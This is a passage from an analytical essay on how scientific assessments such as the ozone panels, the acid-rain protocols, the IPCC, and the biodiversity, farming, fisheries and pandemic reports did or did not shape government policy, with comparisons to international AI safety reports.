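| Isaksen, starting in 1987 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | Small and not significant |

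The result depends on the starting date. Isaksen prefers 1980 because the convention was already in place and the protocol measured cuts from that year. In the published version of the study (2020), Isaksen also concludes that the protocols cut emissions much further than they would otherwise have fallen. However, the gap had already reached 23% by 1985, the year countries signed the protocol, and did not grow in the next five years.

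The binding target therefore cannot have caused most of the gap, unless governments expected it and acted early. If the gap resulted from the 1979 convention and the scientific evidence behind it, the case is encouraging for reports without enforcement powers. But the gap could also have resulted from changes that had little to do with acid rain. France, for example, was replacing oil- and coal-fired power stations with nuclear ones in these years, mainly to reduce its dependence on imported oil. A twin that matched France's emissions in the 1970s would not necessarily have had a similar nuclear programme. Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may simply have been more inclined to ratify.

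The 1994 Oslo Protocol raises a similar doubt about RAINS. Isaksen describes a study by Finus and Tjøtta (2003), who calculated what each country would have done if it had considered only its own costs and benefits. The protocol's targets were very close to those results. RAINS may have helped governments agree on a text, but on this evidence it did not lead them to do much more for their neighbours than they would have done anyway.

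None of these studies tested the influence of the science itself. They compared members of a protocol with non-members, but officials on both sides could read the same research. If that research persuaded all of them to cut emissions, the comparison would show no difference. Finus and Tjøtta's calculation also assumes that governments know what sulphur costs them, which they could have learned only from scientists. The science could therefore have had a large effect even if the protocol had no separate effect. To measure the effect of the science, researchers would need a comparison group of countries that never received the evidence, and no such group existed.

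### What the two cases had in common

Several conditions were present in both cases.

| Condition | Ozone | Acid rain |
|---|---|---|
| A few identifiable pollutants | CFCs and halons | Sulphur dioxide at first |
| Harm within countries that had to act | Skin cancer | Damage to lakes and forests |
| Workable ways to cut emissions | Substitute chemicals | Cleaner fuels and more efficient use of energy |
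| Evidence that governments shared | The joint assessment, then standing panels | Joint monitoring, then RAINS |
| Repeated negotiations | Vienna 1985, Montreal 1987, London 1990 | Geneva 1979, Helsinki 1985, Oslo 1994 |

Two successes cannot show which of these conditions were necessary, since a failed assessment might have met most of them too. The last row helps explain why the scientists' later work could matter. When the Trends Panel reported in 1988, governments already had a treaty and a procedure for tightening it. The American cities that adopted better wording for a letter they already sent were in a similar position.

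The AI reports meet some of these conditions. The Safety Report and the UN panel regularly give governments shared evidence, and the Global Dialogue brings governments together every year, though not to negotiate binding limits. A country could also plausibly suffer harm at home, since its own hospitals and banks may be among the first victims of a dangerous model. But researchers have no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system like the ones inspectors use to measure sulphur from a power station.

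The economics of substitution may be a bigger obstacle. DuPont could stop selling one chemical and sell its customers another. An AI developer that withholds its most capable model can also offer a safer one, but if the safer model does less, customers may go to a competitor. Engineers could make this less likely by finding safeguards that barely reduce performance, and a technology panel could then tell governments which ones worked.

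## The climate panel: strong influence on agendas, weaker influence on emissions

The IPCC has had a harder task than the ozone scientists because fossil fuels are much harder to give up than CFCs. A small number of companies made CFCs, but almost every business and household uses fossil fuels, directly or through the electricity it buys. The IPCC has completed six rounds of assessment since 1988. Governments have negotiated three major climate agreements in that time and many have passed climate laws, but global emissions are far higher than when the panel started.

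### The reports and the treaties

The IPCC published its first assessment in August 1990. Its scientists were certain that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and would warm the planet, but they did not expect to detect the extra warming beyond doubt for at least a decade. Without waiting for that evidence, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty in December with *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The IPCC claims that its report played "a decisive role" in creating the convention.

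But preparations for a treaty had begun before the report came out. Ministers noted in the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* of November 1989 that two UN agencies' governing bodies had already told their staff to prepare for negotiations. Governments would therefore probably have negotiated some kind of treaty without the report. It may have made the negotiations easier by giving all negotiators the same account of the problem.

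The IPCC had little effect on how much governments agreed to do. It had calculated that stopping the rise of carbon dioxide in the air would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. The climate convention contained no binding cuts, and industrial countries agreed only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set binding targets for industrial countries, but governments again decided to negotiate before the main report was ready. They made that decision in Berlin in the spring of 1995, and the IPCC finished its second assessment that December. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The IPCC*, describes this assessment as key input to the Kyoto talks. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on American climate policy, domestic opponents mainly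 objected that China and India did not have to cut emissions. More climate research could not have answered that objection, which was about what other countries would do.

Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, small island states had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C, because rising seas threaten their land. IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to pursue the lower limit, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters article. But politicians adopted this goal when scientists had published relatively little on how to meet it, so the conference invited the IPCC to write a special report on the 1.5°C limit by 2018.

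### From a global finding to a British law

That report led to a change in British law within nine months.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Governments in Paris | Asked for a report on 1.5°C |
| October 2018 | IPCC | Published the report |
| October 2018 | British, Scottish and Welsh ministers | Asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice |
| May 2019 | The committee | Recommended net-zero emissions by 2050 |
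| June 2019 | British Parliament | Approved the new target |

A country or the world reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it adds. The IPCC found that in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, with little or no temporary overshoot, the world's carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It did not say what Britain should do, and Britain's target could not be worked out from the global figure alone, because the world could follow the same path if some countries reached net zero in 2040 and others in 2060.

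The Committee on Climate Change, an independent expert group that advises the British government, turned the global finding into a national recommendation. In *Net Zero* (2019), it argued that Britain should move faster than the world as a whole because it is rich and has emitted a lot in the past. It therefore proposed that Britain reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050. The world as a whole would reach that goal later than net zero for carbon dioxide alone. The proposal was partly a judgment about fairness, which the IPCC leaves to governments.

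The committee also checked whether Britain could meet the target. It examined electricity, heating, transport, farming and other sectors, and found that measures it considered feasible would cut emissions by 96% from 1990 levels. The rest would require more speculative measures. It estimated the cost at 1–2% of national income in 2050, within the range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for a weaker target. A minister could now tell Parliament what the policy would require and roughly what it would cost.

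Britain also had a legal procedure for changing its emissions target. The Climate Change Act of 2008 had set the target at an 80% cut by 2050 and allowed ministers to change it if scientific knowledge or international policy had developed significantly. They first had to take the committee's advice, and Parliament had to approve the change. The government therefore needed only a short order to replace "80%" with "100%". The House of Commons approved it without a vote, and it took effect on 27 June 2019, eight weeks after the committee's advice. Like the American cities that reworded letters they already sent, Britain only had to change an existing policy.

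The IPCC report's role in causing the change is less certain. In March 2016, two and a half years before the report came out, the energy minister Andrea Leadsom had told Parliament that the question was how to put net zero into law, not whether to do it. Sweden passed a net-zero law in 2017. In the spring of 2019, large climate protests blocked roads in London, and Theresa May, about to leave office as prime minister, had reason to want a legacy. But in October 2016 the same committee had advised the government not to change the target yet. The IPCC report gave the committee new evidence and ministers an occasion to ask again. Britain would probably have adopted a net-zero target without the report, but perhaps later or with a different date.

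The law fits poorly with the theory that governments adopt only measures that bring their own country a net benefit. Britain produces about 1% of global emissions, so most of the climate benefit of its cuts goes to other countries. However, the 2050 target required very little of the government that adopted it in 2019, and later governments can drop it. In October 2025 the Conservatives, who had introduced the target, promised to repeal the whole Climate Change Act if they returned to power.

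New Zealand's climate law of November 2019 shows the IPCC's influence more directly. It required the country to cut methane from farming and waste by 24–47% by 2050. The IPCC's 2018 summary gives the same range for the fall in global farm methane in the middle half of its 1.5°C scenarios. New Zealand's lawmakers are very unlikely to have arrived at such specific numbers independently. However, they applied a global range to one country with an unusually large dairy industry. In October 2025 a later government announced that it would lower the target to 14–24%.

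A Dutch court made an IPCC figure legally binding. In 2007 the IPCC reported that industrial countries would need to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 in scenarios consistent with roughly 2°C of warming. The campaign group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for planning too small a cut, and in December 2019 the Supreme Court ordered it to cut emissions by at least 25%. The judges based the government's duty on human rights law and used the IPCC's range to set the size of the cut. The country roughly met the target, partly because travel and production fell during the pandemic.

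### What citation counts can measure

Tracing one law in this way takes a long time, so some researchers have counted citations across many documents instead. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Werner Marx found in *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (2016) that only 1.2% of 191,276 papers on climate change were mentioned in policy documents tracked by Altmetric, a company that monitors mentions of research.

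Researchers later linked climate papers to policy documents in Overton, a larger database released in 2019. They found that the papers cited in those documents had also received significantly more citations from other scientists. They suggested that research often passes from papers into scientific assessments, then into policy briefs and plain-language summaries, then from the briefs into government reports, and finally into laws.

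If this is right, a low count is poor evidence of low influence, because an official who takes a figure from the IPCC's summary will probably cite the summary rather than the hundreds of papers behind it. The British order of 2019 was clearly connected to the 1.5°C report, but its central provision only changes a percentage. Both studies counted individual papers rather than IPCC reports, so they measure the IPCC's influence only indirectly. The researchers who used Overton also suspected considerable gaps in its coverage.

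### Emissions since 1990

Bommasani credits the IPCC with changes in international practice that have "materially" improved climate outcomes. This improvement is not obvious from total emissions. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in November 2025 that the world would emit 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement that year, about two-thirds more than in 1990. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

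However, emissions might have risen even more without climate policy. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser examined this in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), using data on 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. On average, a new climate law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. They estimated that in 2016 global emissions were 5.9 billion tonnes lower because of such laws, more than the United States emitted that year.

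Countries that pass climate laws may already be inclined to cut emissions, the same problem that affects studies of the sulphur protocols. Even if the estimate is right, we do not know how many of the laws exist because of the IPCC. Changes in forecasts of future warming are also hard to attribute to the IPCC. According to the UN Environment Programme, the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement pointed to warming of 3–3.5°C this century, and by 2025 existing policies pointed to 2.8°C. Part of that improvement comes from the falling price of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Subsidies helped lower those prices, but the reasons for them included industrial policy and a wish to import less fuel as well as concern about climate change.

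Britain's emissions illustrate how hard it is to credit a report with changes in conduct. They were about 44% below 1990 levels in 2018 and about 54% below in 2024. Some of the later fall may be due to the net-zero law. But the government had announced the end of coal power in 2015, before the IPCC began writing the 1.5°C report, and many wind farms that opened after 2019 had secured their contracts earlier.

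### Softened summaries, cautious forecasts and convenient scenarios

Some critics think the IPCC would have more influence if governments did not approve its summaries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation (reducing emissions). He complained afterwards that governments had removed nearly 75% of the text on that subject from the summary. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (2026), Crippa and Bayer studied government comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's latest mitigation report. They argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can also bias the summary, though less visibly.

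Governments could not remove the same material from the chapter Stavins had worked on, so a ministry with specialist staff could still find it. Ministers and journalists are much less likely to read the chapter. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) notes that all governments recognise the summary's findings as a factual basis in return for their say over it.

That recognition has limits. Governments approved the summary of the 1.5°C report by consensus in October 2018, but two months later, at UN talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented the conference from officially recognising the report. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* explains that the four countries feared recognising it would look like support for the 1.5°C goal.

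Other critics, including Oppenheimer and Brysse, think the scientists themselves are too cautious about extreme outcomes. The IPCC responded to some of this criticism in its 2021 summary, stating that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. A planner designing a flood barrier can use that figure even though the IPCC considers such a rise unlikely.

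In *The politics of anticipation* (2018), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, use the dispute about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage to argue that the IPCC should take responsibility for how its scenarios make some technologies seem normal. They also argue that it should consider a wider range of futures. The British case gives their argument some support, since the Committee on Climate Change also relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage to reach net zero.

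The choice of models may explain part of the problem. Integrated assessment models combine the economy, energy use and the climate to calculate paths for reducing emissions. In *Changing role of integrated assessment modeling* (2024), Gusheva and colleagues examined the role of these models by tracing the sources of all the IPCC's statements on climate policy since 1990. The reports cited the models at least 10 times more often than their share of climate policy research would suggest, and the summaries cited them 20 times more often, according to *Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments* (2025).

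Some overrepresentation of global models is reasonable, because they can answer questions that a study of one country's carbon tax cannot. The scenarios also offer more choice than critics sometimes suggest. One of the four example paths in the 2018 summary uses no carbon capture and relies on much lower energy demand. But if most models favour the same technologies, readers may mistake a shared assumption for a finding.

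Campaigners in Asia also complain that the scenarios place too much of the burden on poorer countries. The climate scientist Johan Rockström rejects this complaint, arguing that the reports rest on objective, peer-reviewed research from around the world, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Johan Rockströms varning*. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because a scientifically sound model can still divide the work unfairly, as in the example of the two countries and their sulphur.

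### The dispute over the next reports

Some of the countries that make this complaint also want the IPCC to take more time. Its seventh assessment, now under way, will include separate reports on climate science, impacts and mitigation. Many governments want all three by November 2028, when a UN conference will review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The IPCC decides by consensus, and its members failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable at their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

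*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options with fairly similar timelines. Two would finish all three reports by October 2028. Another would delay only the mitigation report, until February 2029, and the slowest would publish the impacts report in April 2029 and the mitigation report in July. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the review ends in June 2028. Even the fastest option would therefore deliver only the climate science report before that phase ends, although ministers would have the other two in time for the conference.

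Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other states supported publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. They argued that a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and governments. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Her concern is real because many authors from poorer countries do this unpaid work on top of their regular jobs.

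Others suspect a political motive. Ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases" in a letter reported in ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The group of least developed countries also opposed a delay, and Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still protect participation, for example by avoiding overlapping reviews. Poor countries are on both sides, so it is hard to explain the whole dispute by fossil fuel interests or by a concern for inclusion. Governments apparently expect the reports to affect the 2028 negotiations, or they would have less reason to argue about a few months.

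Governments at the same meeting failed to agree on a budget. They agreed on one at an online session on 4 December, which lets work continue in 2027, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the panel could publish everything in 2028 only if governments agreed on dates by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on climate science, called the IPCC's account of the December outcome "optimistic" and even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

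### The American withdrawal

The IPCC has also lost the support of its largest funder. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the climate convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The United States had already given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, and it left on 27 January 2026 (UN notice, *United States of America*, 2025). A month later it formally notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (UN notice, *United States of America*, 2026), so in December 2026 the country is still legally a member of the convention.

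The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, but a government can simply stop taking part. The United States did so in March 2025, when it missed a full session for the first time since the panel was founded, and it thereby gave up its chance to influence the wording of the reports. Carbon Brief calculated that the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, but it paid nothing in 2025. American scientists still take part, with universities and charities helping to cover their travel, and 55 authors from American institutions are working on the three main reports.

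The UN panel on AI is less vulnerable to disputes over dates because its founding resolution sets a yearly deadline, but its funding is similarly vulnerable. A government that dislikes the panel's conclusions can decline to pay or argue in 2027 against renewing the panel's terms, although it cannot delete sentences from the report.

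## Assessments that governments ignored or disowned

The IPCC has lost its largest funder, but its findings have been used in a British law and a Dutch court case. Other scientific advice has had much less effect. In 1995, UN officials presented governments with a biodiversity assessment that the governments had not commissioned. Three large food exporters did not fully approve a farming assessment in 2008. European ministers routinely allowed more fishing than scientists advised. A warning about pandemics came out three months before one began.

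These cases suggest that assessments can fail for lack of demand, legitimacy or time, or because of the cost to organised interests. Such explanations are easy to find once the outcome is known, so each needs checking against assessments that succeeded. Poor leadership is an unlikely explanation for the failures in biodiversity and farming. The British chemist Robert Watson chaired the biodiversity assessment and directed the farming one, but he had also chaired the Ozone Trends Panel, whose findings came before the decision to phase out CFCs.

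### The biodiversity assessment of 1995

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect the variety of life, was less than two years old when its members met in Jakarta in November 1995. At the ministers' session, UNEP launched the Global Biodiversity Assessment (UNEP, 1995), a 1,140-page work by more than 1,500 experts. UNEP had commissioned the assessment and shared its cost with the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects.

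Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity neither commissioned UNEP's *Global Biodiversity Assessment* (1995) nor approved its wording. According to a notice in the assessment, even its summary for policymakers was not "an official record" and did not necessarily reflect UNEP's view. A delegate who disliked a finding could therefore treat it as the opinion of some scientists. Scholars of scientific assessments usually consider this one a failure.

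The problem was a lack of demand for this particular assessment, not for biodiversity information in general. At the same conference, governments called for a periodic report of their own, the Global Biodiversity Outlook, according to GBIF's *Fifth Global Biodiversity Outlook GBO5 launch*.

Another possible explanation is that biodiversity had little public support. Zakri (2000), in *Biological Diversity An Uphill Campaign at an Unpropitious Time*, wrote that biodiversity consistently came last among environmental issues in public awareness, and that even many environmentalists gave it only soft support. If he was right, an assessment that governments had requested might have achieved little too. The history of the Outlook supports him. Governments had asked for those reports, yet the fifth edition, in 2020, found that governments had fully met none of the 20 global targets they had set themselves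 for that year.

In 2012 governments founded a permanent body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The main difference from the 1995 project is that governments have more control. They choose the subjects, agree on the scope before work starts, nominate most of the experts and approve each summary line by line. IPBES also uses the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, and helps countries with few specialists take part.

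In 2019 IPBES estimated that around a million species were at risk of extinction, and newspapers around the world reported the figure. Three years later, governments adopted new biodiversity targets, including one to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030. IPBES probably helped to put the problem on the agenda, but a coalition of governments had also campaigned for the 30% target, and adopting it does not ensure that governments will meet it. Government control has not secured permanent support either. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both IPBES and the IPCC.

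### The farming assessment of 2008

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had a mandate from governments. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started it, and about 400 experts wrote it. In April 2008, governments met in Johannesburg to approve the summaries. According to IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*, 58 countries approved the main summary, while Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it.

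One dispute concerned biotechnology. The summary described the evidence on genetically modified crops as mixed, with higher yields in some places and lower in others. It also raised the concern that seed patents could increase farmers' costs and limit their freedom to experiment. The seed companies Monsanto and Syngenta had already left the project because they thought the drafts treated biotechnology unfairly.

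Governments also disagreed about trade. IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary* lists the changes they wanted. The United States proposed stating that opening farm markets to foreign competition "can offer economic benefits" but could do lasting harm in countries without basic institutions. Canada and the United States wanted the text to state that poor countries needed help to adjust to freer trade and benefit from it. The United States also preferred to describe a "progressive evolution" of the rules on patents and similar rights in countries whose policies were still incomplete.

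These differences are more about emphasis than fact. In its sentence on trade, the United States concedes much of the critics' case. But a developing country could quote the summary in trade talks to defend a tariff, so the emphasis mattered to exporters. All three governments still called the assessment a useful or valuable contribution, which kept open the option of using it without accepting its conclusions.

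Shared commercial interests probably explain part of the refusal. Australia and Canada belonged to the Miami Group, a group of exporters in UN talks on the safety of genetically modified organisms, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 May 2008* (2008). The United States was also a member. All three supported an undated statement on trade in biotechnology crops published by the Australian Department of Agriculture. But Paraguay supported the same statement and fully approved the farming summary. China, which joined the United States in objecting that an entire section was unbalanced, also approved it. So neither an interest in biotechnology exports nor an objection to the text was enough to make a government refuse.

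The assessment therefore failed because some audiences did not see it as legitimate. Most participating governments accepted the process, but three of the world's most important farm exporters did not accept the result as balanced. The project's openness may have contributed to this. It brought together companies, campaigners, farmers and governments, and IAASTD reports as a key finding that there are "diverse and conflicting interpretations" of events. That was honest, but a minister looking for an agreed conclusion would have found it hard to use.

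Little is known about what the findings changed. IPBES's catalogue entry, *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*, lists no independent review of the assessment's effect on policy and suggests that the three governments' position may have weakened that effect. Governments never commissioned a second edition. Campaign groups continued to cite the assessment's support for small farms and ecological methods. The Food and Agriculture Organization held a large symposium on such methods in 2014, but the assessment's part in that is unclear.

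The American refusal to endorse the 2026 Safety Report looks similar, although that report does not need any government's approval.

### Fishing quotas above scientific advice

In most fields it is hard to say how far a government has departed from scientific advice. European fisheries are an exception because the advice is a number. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends a sustainable catch in tonnes for each fish stock. EU fisheries ministers then negotiate the legal limit in private. If ICES advises 4,900 tonnes and ministers allow 10,000, the excess is 5,100 tonnes, or 104% of the advice.

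For *Landing the blame* (2016), Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues collected about 3,000 quota decisions from 2001 to 2015 and could compare roughly half of them with ICES advice. On average, ministers set quotas 20% above the advice, an excess of about 471,000 tonnes a year. The researchers counted a quota below the advice as an excess of zero, because ICES recommends a maximum rather than a target, so low quotas for some stocks do not offset excessive quotas for others in the average.

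The table compares the change in quotas that the advice implied for selected countries, on average, with how far their quotas exceeded it.

| Country | Change from previous year's quota under the advice | Average excess, 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | −24% | 37% |
| Spain | −23% | 37% |
| Netherlands | −14% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | −9% | 20% |
| Denmark | +1% | 17% |
| France | +2% | 18% |
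| Finland | +2% | 10% |

Countries that faced larger cuts generally exceeded the advice by more, as we would expect if ministers were protecting their fleets. But part of this pattern is circular, because a country that exceeds the advice one year starts from a higher quota the next and then needs a larger cut to follow the advice. The size of the cut also doesn't explain every case. Quotas for Denmark and France were well above the advice, even though the advice would have allowed them a slight increase.

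Free-riding between EU countries is probably not the main problem. Each country has a roughly fixed share of a stock's quota, so its share of a cut is about the same as its share of the later recovery. But a cut hurts crews and ports immediately, and the stock may not recover until after the minister has left office. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments over quotas were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Free-riding is more plausible with countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Iceland, which can leave the talks and set their own limits. The average excess was 24% where such countries held more than a third of the quota, compared with 19% elsewhere.

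Secrecy also helps ministers avoid blame. The New Economics Foundation (2017), a British think tank that campaigns against overfishing, points out that the public sees the outcome of the negotiations but not who argued for a higher quota. Carpenter, who worked there, and his colleagues had to infer which governments were responsible by looking at which ones benefited, although a government could have benefited from a higher quota without asking for it.

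The gap shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice about as often as before, in roughly seven in ten decisions, but by less. They may have listened more closely to scientists, but some fish stocks also recovered during this period. That would have allowed ICES to recommend larger catches, closing part of the gap even if ministers had not changed their behaviour.

A 2013 reform required the EU to fish all stocks at sustainable levels by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. The study covers only two years of quotas after the reform, too few to measure its effect. Progress in 2016 seemed uneven. Ireland's quotas that year were 26% above the scientific advice and Spain's were 24% above it, according to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016). Spain's excess was down from an earlier average of 37%, while Ireland's was slightly above its earlier average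 of 24%. The European Commission counted 36 stocks with sustainable quotas in 2016, the same number as in 2015.

The 2020 deadline did not end the practice of setting quotas above scientific advice. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld 2020 quotas for several stocks, including cod in the Celtic Sea, for which ICES had advised no catch. Boats catch these fish while fishing for other species, so a quota of zero could have closed other fisheries. In such cases ministers may depart from the advice because following it would cost much more than the stock is worth.

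The main obstacle in this case was the cost to an organised industry, rather than a lack of demand or legitimacy. Governments ask for the advice every year, and EU law requires them to use the best available science. The advice still seems to have had some influence, because a 7% excess is much closer to compliance than a 33% excess. Nobody could make a similar calculation for the Safety Report, since it does not recommend a limit that a government could exceed.

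### The pandemic warning of September 2019

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts, to monitor how prepared the world was for health emergencies. Its first report, *A World at Risk* (2019), warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy.

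The Board went much further than the AI reports do. It called for seven urgent actions and listed signs of progress it expected by September 2020. For example, heads of government were to fund preparedness from their own budgets and appoint a senior coordinator. The Board estimated that an acceptable level of preparedness would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries.

When the warning came out, only about a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. By July 2019, 59 countries had written a national plan for health security and 51 had worked out the cost, but no plan was fully funded. *The 2020 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2020) found that 166 countries reported assessments of their own emergency planning in 2019, 16 fewer than the year before.

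News of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan reached WHO on 31 December 2019, and on 5 January WHO alerted all governments. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes how governments responded. Thailand had activated its emergency centre by 4 January. Vietnam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January. Most governments did much less, even after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The panel called February "a lost month". Many countries took serious action only when their own hospitals were filling up.

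In September 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World in Disorder* concluded that governments and international bodies had made little progress on any of the seven actions. Lack of time is an obvious explanation. Governments usually need most of a year to pass a budget, and the first COVID-19 cases appeared about three months after the board called for the actions. No assessment could have led governments to build vaccine factories or train thousands of nurses in that time.

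But governments had heard the same message for years. The Independent Panel counted 16 reports by 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2011, and found that governments had carried out few of their suggestions. Lack of time therefore explains why the 2019 report failed, but weak demand between emergencies better explains why the world was unprepared. The Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Governments did not have to overcome a powerful industry, but a health minister who prepares for a pandemic that never comes has little to show voters.

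Most of the governments that acted first had dealt with SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. They had access to the same reports as other governments, so they probably acted sooner because of their experience and the plans and organisations left from earlier outbreaks. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

It is less clear that following the Board's advice would have saved many lives. The Independent Panel found that preparedness scores were unrelated to how well countries contained COVID-19. The United States ranked highest on one index and still suffered badly. But *The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2021) cites evidence that countries with higher self-assessed scores had fewer cases and deaths in the first 30 days. The two findings are based on different measures and periods, and richer countries may have detected more of their cases.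 A government could probably improve its score without becoming much better at making decisions in a crisis.

The International Health Regulations bind governments but contain no penalties for those that ignore them, and they were not enough to make most countries prepare either. A WHO review after the pandemic began found much of the regulations appropriate but countries' implementation insufficient, according to *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*.

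### Did successful assessments have the same weaknesses?

Three of the four weaknesses also appear in the successful ozone and climate cases, so none of the three can explain a failure by itself.

| Weakness | Failure | Success despite the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No request from the treaty's members | 1995 biodiversity assessment | The ozone assessment of 1985 |
| Important governments withheld support | 2008 farming assessment | The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C |
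| An organised industry would lose money | Fishing quotas | Controls on CFCs |
| Very little time | 2019 pandemic warning | None |

No treaty's members had requested the ozone assessment either, but NASA, a US government agency, had helped produce it, so it had a powerful user from the start. UNEP's biodiversity assessment had no comparable user. Demand from one influential government may be enough, and the Outlook shows that a formal request from all governments can still lead to little action.

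The IPCC's 2018 report affected British policy despite opposition from the United States and three other governments, because Britain had its own advisory committee and a law it could amend. Few countries had anything similar for farming. A disowned assessment can therefore still influence the governments that accept it, but this is of limited use when the governments that don't accept it are the ones whose conduct matters most. On farm trade, the views of the United States mattered more than those of most of the 58 countries that approved the summary.

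None of the successful cases is comparable to a three-month deadline. Britain already had a legal procedure in place and still needed about eight months to adopt its net-zero target. Thailand and Singapore acted within weeks of an alert, but they were responding to an actual outbreak and already had plans. The time a government needs seems to depend heavily on the procedures and plans it already has, so it is hard to tell whether a government that missed the deadline lacked time or preparation.

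Changes in the cost to industry distinguish the cases better. CFC producers resisted controls until they could sell substitutes. Fisheries had most of the conditions found in the ozone and acid rain cases, including a clear target, harm at home, shared evidence and yearly negotiations. Ministers still set catch limits above the scientific advice, so those conditions were not sufficient. Fisheries lacked an affordable alternative for those who had to cut back, because a crew that cannot fish for cod often has nothing equally profitable to catch.

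This explanation has some independent support, because Parson and Falkner had stressed the importance of substitutes in the ozone case without reference to fishing. But it rests on a handful of assessments that scholars remember because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. A stricter test would be to rate new assessments for demand, legitimacy, cost and time when they are published, before anyone knows how governments will respond.

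## How scientific bodies gave countries common measures

Fisheries ministers voted on new quotas every year, so they could depart from scientific advice each time. Some other findings have had a more lasting effect because governments or voters agreed in advance to use them. When a country reports its methane emissions, limits a nuclear worker's radiation dose or lists a chemical as a cause of cancer, it may be relying on scientists who have no power over it. Their findings take effect because another institution, such as a treaty conference or a standards agency, writes them into a rule. If many countries adopt the same measure, their policies can also work together, since officials in one country can use another's figures.

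### Adding cows to power stations

Climate treaties cover several greenhouse gases, so governments need a way to add them up. The IPCC supplied guidelines for estimating the emissions from each source, and factors for converting amounts of other gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. Each factor is the warming effect of a tonne of the gas over a chosen period, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2013 report gave methane a factor of 28 over 100 years.

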